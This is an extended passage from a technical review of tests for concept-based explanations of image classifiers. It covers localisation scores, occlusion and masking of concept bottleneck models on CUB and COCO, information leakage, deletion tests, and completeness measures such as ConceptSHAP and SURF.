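Kuroki and Yamasaki tested CE-FAM, which learns from a vision-language model without outlines, on a wider range of concepts. They use a measure that corrects for the size of the region, because a random map overlaps more with a large region than with a small one. They keep the brightest n% of a map, calculate its IoU with the outline, and repeat this for different values of n. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

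region accuracy = (A − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

A random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows CE-FAM's average scores for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The first row uses outlines of the objects the networks were trained to classify, and the other rows use Broden.

| Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 0.614 | 0.671 |
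| Objects | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| Parts | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Colours | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Materials | 0.241 | 0.253 |

The maps locate the trained classes fairly well but are much less accurate for parts and colours. With the ResNet-50, 74% of the maps for ImageNet classes scored above 0.5, compared with 11% of those for parts. High scores are also easier to get for classes, because a map that highlighted the main object regardless of the concept would often score well. Most bird concepts in CUB are of the harder kinds, since 82 of the 112 are colours, usually of a particular body part.

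Combining channels helped only modestly. With the ResNet-50, CE-FAM averaged 0.239 across the four Broden categories, while the better of two methods that match each concept to a single channel averaged 0.220. The comparison favours the single-channel methods, because their averages leave out concepts they could not match to a channel. For colours, single channels did better (0.279 against 0.179). Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that using more adds noise.

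CE-FAM's reported average rises to 0.361 when the outline is used to pick the best of four candidate maps for each concept, one per layer. A user who doesn't already know where the concept is can't choose the map this way.

The same problem can affect SAEs, where an analyst may search thousands of directions for the one that best matches a label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* shows that larger SAEs match image labels better partly because they offer more candidates, so it subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Tests that search for the direction that best overlaps an outline need a similar correction.

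### Directions from vision transformers

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained an SAE on the patch tokens of CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and compared its concept maps with outlines in 2,000 images of scenes. It scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a map's marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map marks. The SAE maps scored 0.399, while attention maps from two models that generate text about images scored 0.302 and 0.098.

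This is good evidence that some directions in a transformer have useful locations. But a random map's score on this measure equals the share of the image that the region fills, so large regions are easier, and the maps did best on large regions. The evidence is therefore stronger for concepts like "sky" or "road" than for "red wing". As noted earlier, some SAE directions have no clear location, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing where SAE directions are most active can fail to explain them.

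Another way to get a concept vector from CLIP is to encode the concept's name. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the resulting concept scores depend on the concept being in the image. They compared images of a class with and without a concept typical of that class, as well as images of another class that never has the concept.

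On CUB, the average score was 15.58 for images with the concept, 15.61 for images without it, and 12.73 for images of the other class. Images without the concept scored higher than those with it in half of the comparisons on CUB, and in 40% on ImageNet and on a set of monument photographs. The score mainly reflects the image's class, so it can be high even when the body part is missing. A map of the score for such an image would still have bright areas, but they could not mark the part.

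The researchers try to correct this by separating the object's contributions to the score from those of its surroundings. On outlines of object parts, this raised the average IoU by only about 1.5 percentage points, from 46.2%. Even the starting figure is hard to interpret, because many such tests average the IoU of the part with that of the background. A map that marks nothing would then score 47.5% for a part that fills 5% of the image.

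### Interpreting matches and mismatches

When a map matches a marked region, the activations point most strongly along the vector at the grid positions where people see the concept. The match is more convincing when the test also rules out simpler explanations. Otherwise, a map for "wing" that only finds the bird would pass. The map should be closer to the wing than to the bird's other parts, and it should follow the wing when the bird is near the edge of the picture.

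A match between a map and a marked region also doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. In Motzkus and colleagues' experiments, vectors based on averages generally located concepts poorly, but removing the pixels ranked highest in their maps was especially effective at lowering the detection score. The researchers suggest that these vectors include more of the context, which the detector also uses. A map can therefore show what matters for the output better than another map that outlines the concept more accurately.

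The same low score can come from the map, the vector, the network or a marked point that represents the region poorly. In Lucieri and colleagues' drawn images, for example, the mapping method made a large difference.

Comparisons that change only one thing, such as Motzkus and colleagues' comparison of vectors, can narrow down the cause. To judge a single map, we need to know what the concept score depends on. In Huang and colleagues' example, from a CBM trained on concept labels, the map for "grey forehead" was brightest on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the photograph, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. The model was therefore predicting the forehead's colour mostly from something else, and leaving the head out of the map was largely correct. Showing that the model used the underside would require removing that too.

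## Tests that hide the region where the concept appears

When Huang and colleagues removed a bird's head and the probability of a grey forehead barely moved, they were using a simple occlusion test. If a concept score depends on the wing, covering the wing should lower it, and covering the tail should not. With s for the concept score,

drop for a region = s(photograph) − s(photograph with the region covered)

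The drop for the wing should be clearly larger than the drops for other regions of the same photograph.

This test needs no concept map, so a faulty mapping method can't affect the result.

The main weakness of hiding a region is that the covered photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on. A black disc over a wing also adds a hard edge and a dark circle, which may affect the concept score. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that removing any region can change the score just by disrupting the image, so they compare the target with control regions in the same photograph. The controls are other marked parts of similar area and copies of the target's outline moved elsewhere on the object. They fill each region with a soft-edged mixture of blurred content, average values and noise.

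A small drop in the score can also be misleading, because the score may still depend on the covered region. If a red wing and a red head are each enough for a high score, covering one changes little, even though the score depends on both. Measuring the drop in probability can also make it look small. For example, when a raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

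### From saliency maps to masks

The first evidence that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) predict concepts from the wrong part of the image came from saliency maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced the concept predictions of CBMs trained on CUB back to the pixels. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. These maps came from a few example images, and the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

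*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. A map that looks right for one concept may therefore be nearly the same as the maps for several others, which is another reason to distrust single maps.

Raman and colleagues measured the dependence on other regions directly with three metrics. Let g_j(x) be the predicted probability of concept j in image x.

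- **Perturbation.** Keep the concept's own region fixed and search for the changes to all other pixels that move g_j the most. The metric is this largest change, averaged over concepts.
- **Intervention.** Compare the image with real images that have the same label for concept j, and take the largest difference in g_j.
- **Masking.** Cover the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept, and compare the average absolute changes in g_j.

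The perturbation metric is the harshest because its search can produce images unlike any real photograph. The intervention metric uses only real images, but two red wings can look quite different, which may account for some of the measured difference.

The researchers first used drawn images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square, chosen independently. The concepts are statements such as "triangle on the left", so the shape on the right carries no information about whether that concept is present. Every network in their main comparison predicted the concepts perfectly, but the perturbation metric was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse even when the researchers held the number of parameters or the size of the receptive field constant. Neither adversarial training nor a penalty on large weights solved the problem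 without reducing accuracy.

A seven-layer CBM normally used the right position, although a deliberate search could find pixels elsewhere that changed its prediction. It had the worst possible perturbation score, 1.0, but in the masking test, covering the concept's own shape changed its prediction by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. A change of 0.5 is about what we would expect if the model made the same prediction whenever the concept's shape was covered, since that prediction would be wrong half the time.

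On CUB, the masking results were much worse. The researchers blacked out pixels up to 30% of the image width from a part's marked centre, except those closer to another part. They also ran tests on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are whole objects such as bowls. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and a ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution over such lists.

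| Model | CUB: own region | CUB: unrelated region | COCO: own region | COCO: unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For CEM and ProbCBM, predictions on CUB changed by at most 3.5 percentage points whichever region the researchers covered. The plain CBM's predictions changed by about 11 points, but the change was almost the same for both regions. Filling the masks with average values instead of black gave similar results. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), label-free CBMs, which learn their concepts without human labels, also kept 87 to 90% of their concept scores after the researchers deleted the concept's region.

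Raman and colleagues recommend CEM and ProbCBM, partly because they did better on the perturbation metric. The masking results do little to support this advice, because a small reaction to unrelated regions is a good sign only if the model reacts strongly to the right one. On the drawn shapes, CEM's prediction changed by 0.380 when the right shape was covered and by 0.355 when a different shape was covered, so it was far less selective than the plain CBM.

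The plain CBM was also more selective on COCO than on CUB. Whole objects may be easier to separate than body parts, but the labels also differ, since COCO's describe each image and the CUB labels in common use describe each species.

### What shared labels teach a model

One annotator labelled each CUB photograph for 312 attributes. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, producing labels shared by all photographs of that species, and kept 112 attributes. Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues examined the consequences in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

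The shared species labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were most certain of raises agreement to about 84%, so uncertainty explains little of the gap. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, for instance because only a minority of the species' photographs show it. In the rest, the species label marks a concept as present that the annotator did not see, often because the bird's pose or something else hid the part.

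Suppose 60% of a species' photographs show a red wing patch, and the rest show females without one or birds with hidden wings. The vote marks the patch as present in all of them. By these labels, a model that predicts the patch only when it is visible will be wrong for 40% of the photographs, while one that predicts it whenever it recognises the species will always be right. The same holds for the other 111 concepts, so a model that recognises the species by its head can get every label right without using any other part of the bird.

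A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82% against the shared labels, but Koh and colleagues' CBMs scored about 97%. A score this far above 82% suggests that the model predicts what is typical of the species, although 82% is not a firm ceiling because annotators make mistakes, such as labelling the tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In the audit, a CBM and a CEM trained on shared labels matched those labels about 95% of the time and the annotators' labels about 81% of the time.

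Shared labels cause problems even when they are all correct. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on drawn images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the class was the type of poker hand. In one version the three cards were random, and in the other each class always had the same three cards. Every labelled card was visible, and concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both versions.

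Layer-wise relevance propagation placed 70 to 80% of most concepts' positive relevance on the right card when the cards were random, but only a low share when the hands were fixed. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the same hand, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands with different companions, and the model located it correctly. The version with fixed hands also used fewer cards, 11 instead of 52, but the difference between cards within that version supports the explanation that the model fails to distinguish cards that always appear together.

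The results for chest x-rays were less clear. With one fixed set of findings, the maps for all the findings in an x-ray looked alike. Using labels for each x-ray made the maps more distinct, but for every finding, on average less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the radiologists' outlines.

Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept is strongly correlated with enough others, a predictor can achieve low error using only those others. In their experiments, training on more combinations of concepts made predictions more stable on the intervention metric.

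### How class information enters concept scores

A concept score can also contain more information about the class than the concept itself does, which researchers call leakage. A truthful yes-or-no answer to "red wing?" only divides the 200 species into two groups. But a score between 0 and 1 can be 0.91 for one red-winged species and 0.97 for another, and the final classifier can learn to tell them apart.

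Margeloiu and colleagues used knee x-rays to show that a concept score can contain information beyond the concept itself. They trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with only one concept each and compared them with a classifier that received the concept's true value. The classifier predicted the severity grade with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. CBMs that learned to predict the concept and the grade together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. Because they did better than the classifier, their single score must have contained other information about the grade. CBMs that learned the two predictions independently had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the classifier's.

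Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage on CUB by first training classifiers to identify species from the annotators' labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used CBMs exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit because the labels are noisy, and a yes-or-no label for "red wing" omits the shade of red, which a model could legitimately use.

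The extra accuracy can come from information in the concept scores or from information that bypasses them. To find out which, the researchers froze each model and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on its concept scores alone. With shared labels, CEM identified 76.9% of species, but a probe on its concept scores identified only 69.7%. A probe on its internal lists of numbers reached 75.0%, so most of the missing information was in those lists, where a user would not see it. The gap was larger with labels for each photograph, where CEM identified 67.5% of species and the probe on its scores identified 52.2%.

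The plain CBM had a smaller gap, 72.6% against 69.0%, so most of its species information was in the scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no only lowered the probe's accuracy to 68.5%. Rounding is a common remedy for leakage, but it can't help much here because the 112 shared labels already identify the species.

To find out how species information gets into the concept scores, the researchers trained variants of one model. Some used BagNet, a convolutional network in which each grid position can use only a small square patch of the image. Each concept score came from the best-matching position, and the researchers again used a probe to measure the species information in the scores.

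| Network | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the network to 33-pixel patches cut the recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%, not far above the 37.5% from the annotators' labels. Training the same network jointly on species raised the recoverable accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Species training made the scores match their named concepts less well, even when each score came from a small patch.

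The drop from 72% to 43% probably overstates the leakage. A small patch hides the rest of the bird, including legitimate evidence such as the shape of a whole wing. The networks also differ in other ways, and the researchers do not present the comparison as an exact breakdown of the causes.

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Small patches also remove the uncertainty that large receptive fields add to concept maps. In BagNet-33, the evidence for a score must be inside the 33-pixel patch that produced it.

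In the audit, the researchers checked whether each concept's strongest patch was near the right body part. A patch passed if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the point marked for that part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only cases in which the concept was present, the annotator was fairly certain, the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept. The table compares models trained on the two kinds of label.

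| Body part | Labels shared by species | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so with shared labels the tail and leg concepts did worse than randomly placed points would. This is expected if their strongest patches were usually on the head. Limiting a score to a small patch therefore does not ensure that the patch contains the concept. Both models used the same network, so the difference comes from the labels.

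Labels for each photograph helped, but not enough to separate similar concepts reliably. The researchers also compared concepts with the same description but different parts, such as "white throat" and "white belly". The strongest patch was closer to the concept's own part than to the other part 56.9% of the time with labels for each photograph and 51.9% with shared labels, where guessing would give 50%.

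The occlusion test used models trained on shared labels. The researchers blurred the part named in each concept, a random region, or an unrelated part, and recorded how much the concept score dropped. The drops below for the control regions are calculated from the differences they report.

| Model | Drop: named part | Drop: random region | Drop: unrelated part | Species prediction changed by blurring the named part |
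|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 model | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |

The BagNet model's scores run from −1 to 1 and CEM's from 0 to 1, so the rows are not directly comparable. Blurring the named part lowered the BagNet model's scores much more than blurring a random region did, but blurring an unrelated part still caused a drop about two thirds as large. CEM's scores hardly changed whichever region was blurred.

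The average for the BagNet model hides a large difference between body parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the corresponding concepts by only 0.135. Comparing only with random regions would have made the model look much better, because random regions often miss the head.

For CEM, blurring the named part changed the predicted species in about a fifth of cases while the concept score stayed nearly the same. Some of these changes may have occurred because blurring disrupted the image generally, and probabilities near 0 or 1 may hide changes in the raw scores. Even so, a user would see a different species with almost no change in the concept score meant to help explain it.

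### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. He defines two kinds using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

task leakage: I(concept score; class) > I(concept label; class)

inter-concept leakage: I(score for concept i; label for concept j) > I(label for concept i; label for concept j)

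Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure for each kind.

The case for leakage is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate. For example, if a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to it will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and each concept's contribution stays in a separate component that a user can change. He calls the second condition "localization", meaning a place in the model's internal numbers rather than in the image.

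In his main example, a CBM has only 22 of CUB's concepts. A version with very little leakage identified 47.6% of species. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. During training, he replaced the predicted concepts with their true labels and penalised the hybrid if it still got the species wrong. With a strong penalty, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's predictions. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights for each species matched those of the low-leakage model, about as many as two low-leakage models share. Without the penalty, an average of 2.0 matched.

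This is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its decisions. The gain of almost 26 percentage points came from unnamed activations, and similar top weights do not show how much the 500 others contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. That is a fair reply if the goal is to correct predictions, but it does not support the claim that a prediction rests on the named concepts.

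The hybrid's good concept predictions do not show that it uses the right parts of the image either, because they were tested against the shared labels. A "red wing" score computed entirely from the bird's head can match those labels perfectly and, by the definitions above, have no leakage. Leakage and dependence on the wrong region are therefore separate problems, as Raman and colleagues also stress.

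Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They call CUB's concept list incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full list of 112 complete. The list is complete when judged by the shared labels, which give each species its own profile, but incomplete when judged by the annotators' labels for a single photograph, which often don't identify the species.

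### What carries over to ordinary concept vectors

The masking and blurring results above come from CBMs, not from concept vectors learned from probe images in an ordinary classifier. The closest test of such vectors so far is by Lucieri and colleagues, who moved a black patch over the images. Covering the right shape often lowered the concept score, but the images were drawn and the shapes determined the class.

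The problem with labels also affects concept vectors whenever an analyst uses CUB's shared labels to choose probe images. Huang and colleagues used these shared labels for their post-hoc CBMs. Some positive images for "red wing" may then show no red wing, and the vector may separate groups of species instead of separating red wings from other wings. An analyst can reduce this risk by checking each probe image and including many species. Large receptive fields are also a problem for concept vectors, because most of them come from the same kinds of network.

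Long activations inflate dot-product scores in CBMs, as they do for the outlier tokens in vision transformers. In a standard CBM, the audit found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of an image's activations and the number of concepts with extreme scores. A post-hoc CBM also uses dot products, so an image with long activations could score high on many concepts.

The effects of joint training do not carry over directly to concept vectors, because learning a concept vector leaves the network unchanged. This may be one reason why post-hoc CBMs produced better-placed maps than CBMs trained on concept labels in Huang and colleagues' tests on convolutional networks. But a frozen bird classifier has already learned to tell species apart, so its activations contain plenty of species information that a concept vector can pick up. To measure how much of a vector's score comes from the named part,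 researchers could choose probe images using per-photograph labels, then blur that part in new photographs and compare the drop in score with the drop from blurring the head.

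## Tests that delete concepts or rebuild the classifier's output

Covering a bird's wing tests what a concept score depends on, but not whether the predicted class depends on the concept. To test that, researchers mainly either delete concepts and measure how much the class output falls, or try to rebuild the output from the explanation alone.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

A deletion test starts with concepts ranked by their importance for a class. The researcher removes them one by one, most important first, and records the classifier's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output falls steeply at first and levels off once only unimportant concepts remain. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds the most important ones first, so the output should rise quickly.

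To test ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues deleted concepts from the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut each photograph into segments and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. Keeping only those five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Five concepts can cover most of an object, though, so removing them may leave too little for any network to recognise. The researchers also removed concepts in random order, but this only partly controls for the amount of image removed, because important concepts may have larger segments.

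In another experiment, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network named the right class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% of the time for over half of them. With 1,000 classes to choose from, guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. Scattered patches of zebra skin were enough for the network to answer "zebra". This result is harder to dismiss because a strange image can easily spoil a correct answer but is unlikely to produce one by accident this often.

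Fel and colleagues delete concepts from the activations. CRAFT describes an image by one coefficient per concept, so they set a coefficient to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. They calculate importance in a similar way. They multiply each coefficient by a random number M between 0 and 1 and record how the class output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

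importance of i = E[Var(Y | every M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in Y when only concept i changes, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the importances are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. They are the same for Y = 3M₁ − M₂, because squaring removes the minus sign. If Y = M₁M₂, each concept has an importance of 4/7, and the sum exceeds 1 because the index counts their joint effect once for each concept.

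On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking the same concepts by TCAV score. The comparison is fair in that only the ranking differs. But the Sobol index has a built-in advantage because it is computed by shrinking coefficients and the test sets coefficients to zero, while the TCAV score is based on tiny steps.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, return to the pixels with a method called HU-MCD. It takes segments from a general-purpose segmentation model and groups those with related activations. Each concept is a subspace spanned by several directions instead of a single vector, an idea from *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023). A leftover subspace holds whatever the concepts miss. If a_l is the part of the activations in concept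 l's subspace, and w lists the class's weights in the final layer, then, apart from a constant,

logit = Σ_l (w · a_l) + w · a_leftover

The contributions add up exactly only because the sum includes the leftover term. In the illustrated example, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66 out of 1, so they leave a substantial part unexplained.

Kumar and Ahuja list the choices behind these tests. They also list CDISCO, which finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, another way of factorising activations.

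| Method | Where it deletes | How it deletes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey fill | Class accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Fill based on the surrounding image | Class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masking inside the network | Class accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey fill | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Set to zero | Class accuracy |
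| CRAFT | Concept coefficients | Set to zero | Class logit |

With so many differences, the published scores cannot rank the methods against each other.

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark. One reason is that there is no agreed definition of deleting a concept. A deletion should remove one concept completely without changing the others, but this can't be guaranteed when concept vectors overlap.

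The vectors used earlier were (1, 0) for "grey" and (0.8, 0.6) for "striped". An image with activations (2.8, 0.6) is twice the first vector plus once the second. Setting the "grey" coefficient to zero leaves (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product with "grey" is still 0.8, so a linear classifier might still detect grey. Removing everything that points along "grey" instead would leave (0, 0.6). The dot product with "grey" would then be 0, but the one with "striped" would fall from 2.6 to 0.36, so this would remove most of the stripes too.

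Deleting pixels poses a similar problem, because cutting out a wing's redness also cuts out the wing. Choi, Lim and colleagues note that HU-MCD finds concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with colours, textures and subtypes such as military aircraft.

The other objection is that the altered input is unlike real data, and the output may fall for that reason. Covering part of a photograph has the same problem. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this weakness. The attackers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features.

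In an earlier preprint, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) tested both concerns. The deletion scores depended on how they deleted the concepts. As they removed more concepts found by clustering or non-negative factorisation, a detector flagged more of the resulting activations as unlike real ones. Deleting concepts found by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation, caused few such warnings. But it moved the activations towards the dataset average, which looks normal, and they doubt that this deletes the concepts at all.

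To avoid unrealistic inputs, Grobrügge and colleagues leave the hidden part of the image unfilled. They pass the image and its mask through the network together and, after the first layer, discard activations that depend only on hidden pixels. This prevents grey patches and lets a segment keep its size and shape. However, the first layer still processes a narrow band around the segment, and the outline of a large background region can reveal the object that was cut out of it. To reduce this problem, they shrink masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, a solution they call pragmatic.

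Unrealistic activations also matter less at the last layer. If only a linear step follows, deleting concept k with coefficient u_k and vector v_k lowers the logit by exactly u_k(w · v_k), however unrealistic the remaining activations are. Kumar and colleagues accept that their second objection is weaker there. But in that case, we can calculate the drop from the weights without running a deletion test.

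Deletion is still useful for comparing two rankings of the same concepts, as Fel and colleagues did, because any damage from the deletion method affects both. A steep deletion curve by itself is much weaker evidence, even for models built around their concepts, such as FaCT, whose deletion curves Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report.

### Completeness

The alternative leaves the input alone and asks whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce the output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for this along with a method called ConceptSHAP:

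completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

A small two-layer network is trained to turn the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original classifier then predicts a class from them. Completeness is the rebuilt version's accuracy above guessing divided by the original model's accuracy above guessing. If the original model is right 80% of the time, the rebuilt version 66% and guessing 10%, completeness is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8.

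The completeness score can reveal concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Adding a concept raises the output in half of the images and lowers it in the other half, so TCAV may find no consistent influence. The completeness score is 0 when only one concept is known and 1 when both are.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts can be added. If "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "grass" alone has 0.4, and both together have 0.8, then "striped" adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its importance is 0.5. "Grass" adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its importance is 0.3. The two importances sum to the joint completeness of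 0.8.

Completeness measures whether the prediction can be decoded from the concepts, which is different from whether the classifier uses them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes this clear for the simplest case, a single concept c and a prediction h that are both either −1 or +1. The main term of the score then reduces to

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ)

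where ℓ takes the values −1 and +1. If 90% of images with snow get the answer "husky" and 90% of those without snow get "wolf", both expected values have a size of 0.8 and the term is 0.9. The formula contains only how often the concept and the answer go together, so it can't show whether the classifier uses the snow.

### Rebuilding the logits with a linear rule

SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's measure, uses a linear surrogate with no network to train:

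rebuilt logit for class i = Σ_k importance_i,k × concept score_i,k

It then compares the rebuilt logits ŷ with the model's logits y, and the corresponding probabilities p̂ and p, over C classes:

logit error = average over images of (1/C) Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|

probability error = average over images of ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

The probability error ranges from 0 to 1. An error of 0.2 means that one fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. In a small example, an image scores 2 for "striped" and 1 for "mane", and both classes use the same two concepts.

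| | Zebra | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of "striped" | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Importance of "mane" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilt logit | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Model's logit | 3 | 1 |
| Rebuilt probability | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Model's probability | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Each logit is off by 0.5 and each probability by 0.072, so these are the logit error and the probability error. The two measures can disagree. Adding 5 to both of the model's logits would give a logit error of 5 but a probability error of 0, since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With 100 classes, an error of 5 in the predicted class's logit alone gives a logit error of only 0.05, although it could change which class is predicted.

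### A check with random explanations

Nobody has a set of real explanations whose faithfulness is already known, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations with a known order of faithfulness. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept vector, which is the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, and the concept's importance is the weight vector's original length. Multiplying the concept's score by its importance then gives the class's logit exactly, up to a constant. The second explanation keeps these vectors but draws the importances at random between 0 and 1. In the third, both the vectors and the importances are random.

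The researchers compared SURF with two earlier measures. ICE, the factorisation method that preceded CRAFT, runs the original classifier on activations rebuilt from the concepts. ConceptSHAP's measure uses a trained network. The table shows how often the rebuilt output has the same top class as the model's output, followed by the probability error.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
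|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's measure does not use importances, so it cannot detect when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure scores the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. It also relies on an extra network with about a million trainable parameters, so the result may depend as much on how well that network trains as on the explanation. SURF is the only measure whose error rises at each step.

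The 97.5% shows why the top class alone is not enough to judge an explanation. With random importances, the top class usually stays the same even though the probabilities are badly wrong. Part of the 0.862 error may come from scale, since importances below 1 can make all the rebuilt logits too small and the probabilities nearly equal. But scale can't explain all of it, because the correlation between the model's ranking of the classes and the rebuilt ranking also fell, from 1.00 to 0.13.

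### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, with five concepts per output. Besides Caltech-101, they used a network that predicts facial attributes from portraits and a vision transformer that estimates age. The age column shows the difference between the rebuilt age and the model's estimate. Dashes mark methods that did not fit the task or the network.

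| Method | Objects: same top class | Objects: probability error | Attributes: accuracy | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 76.1% | – |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 51.0% | – |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | – | – |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

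Even the best method, the SAE, misplaces about a fifth of the probability on the object task. Its age error of 3.67 years is also large, given the model's own average error of 5.14 years. MCD did best on attributes.

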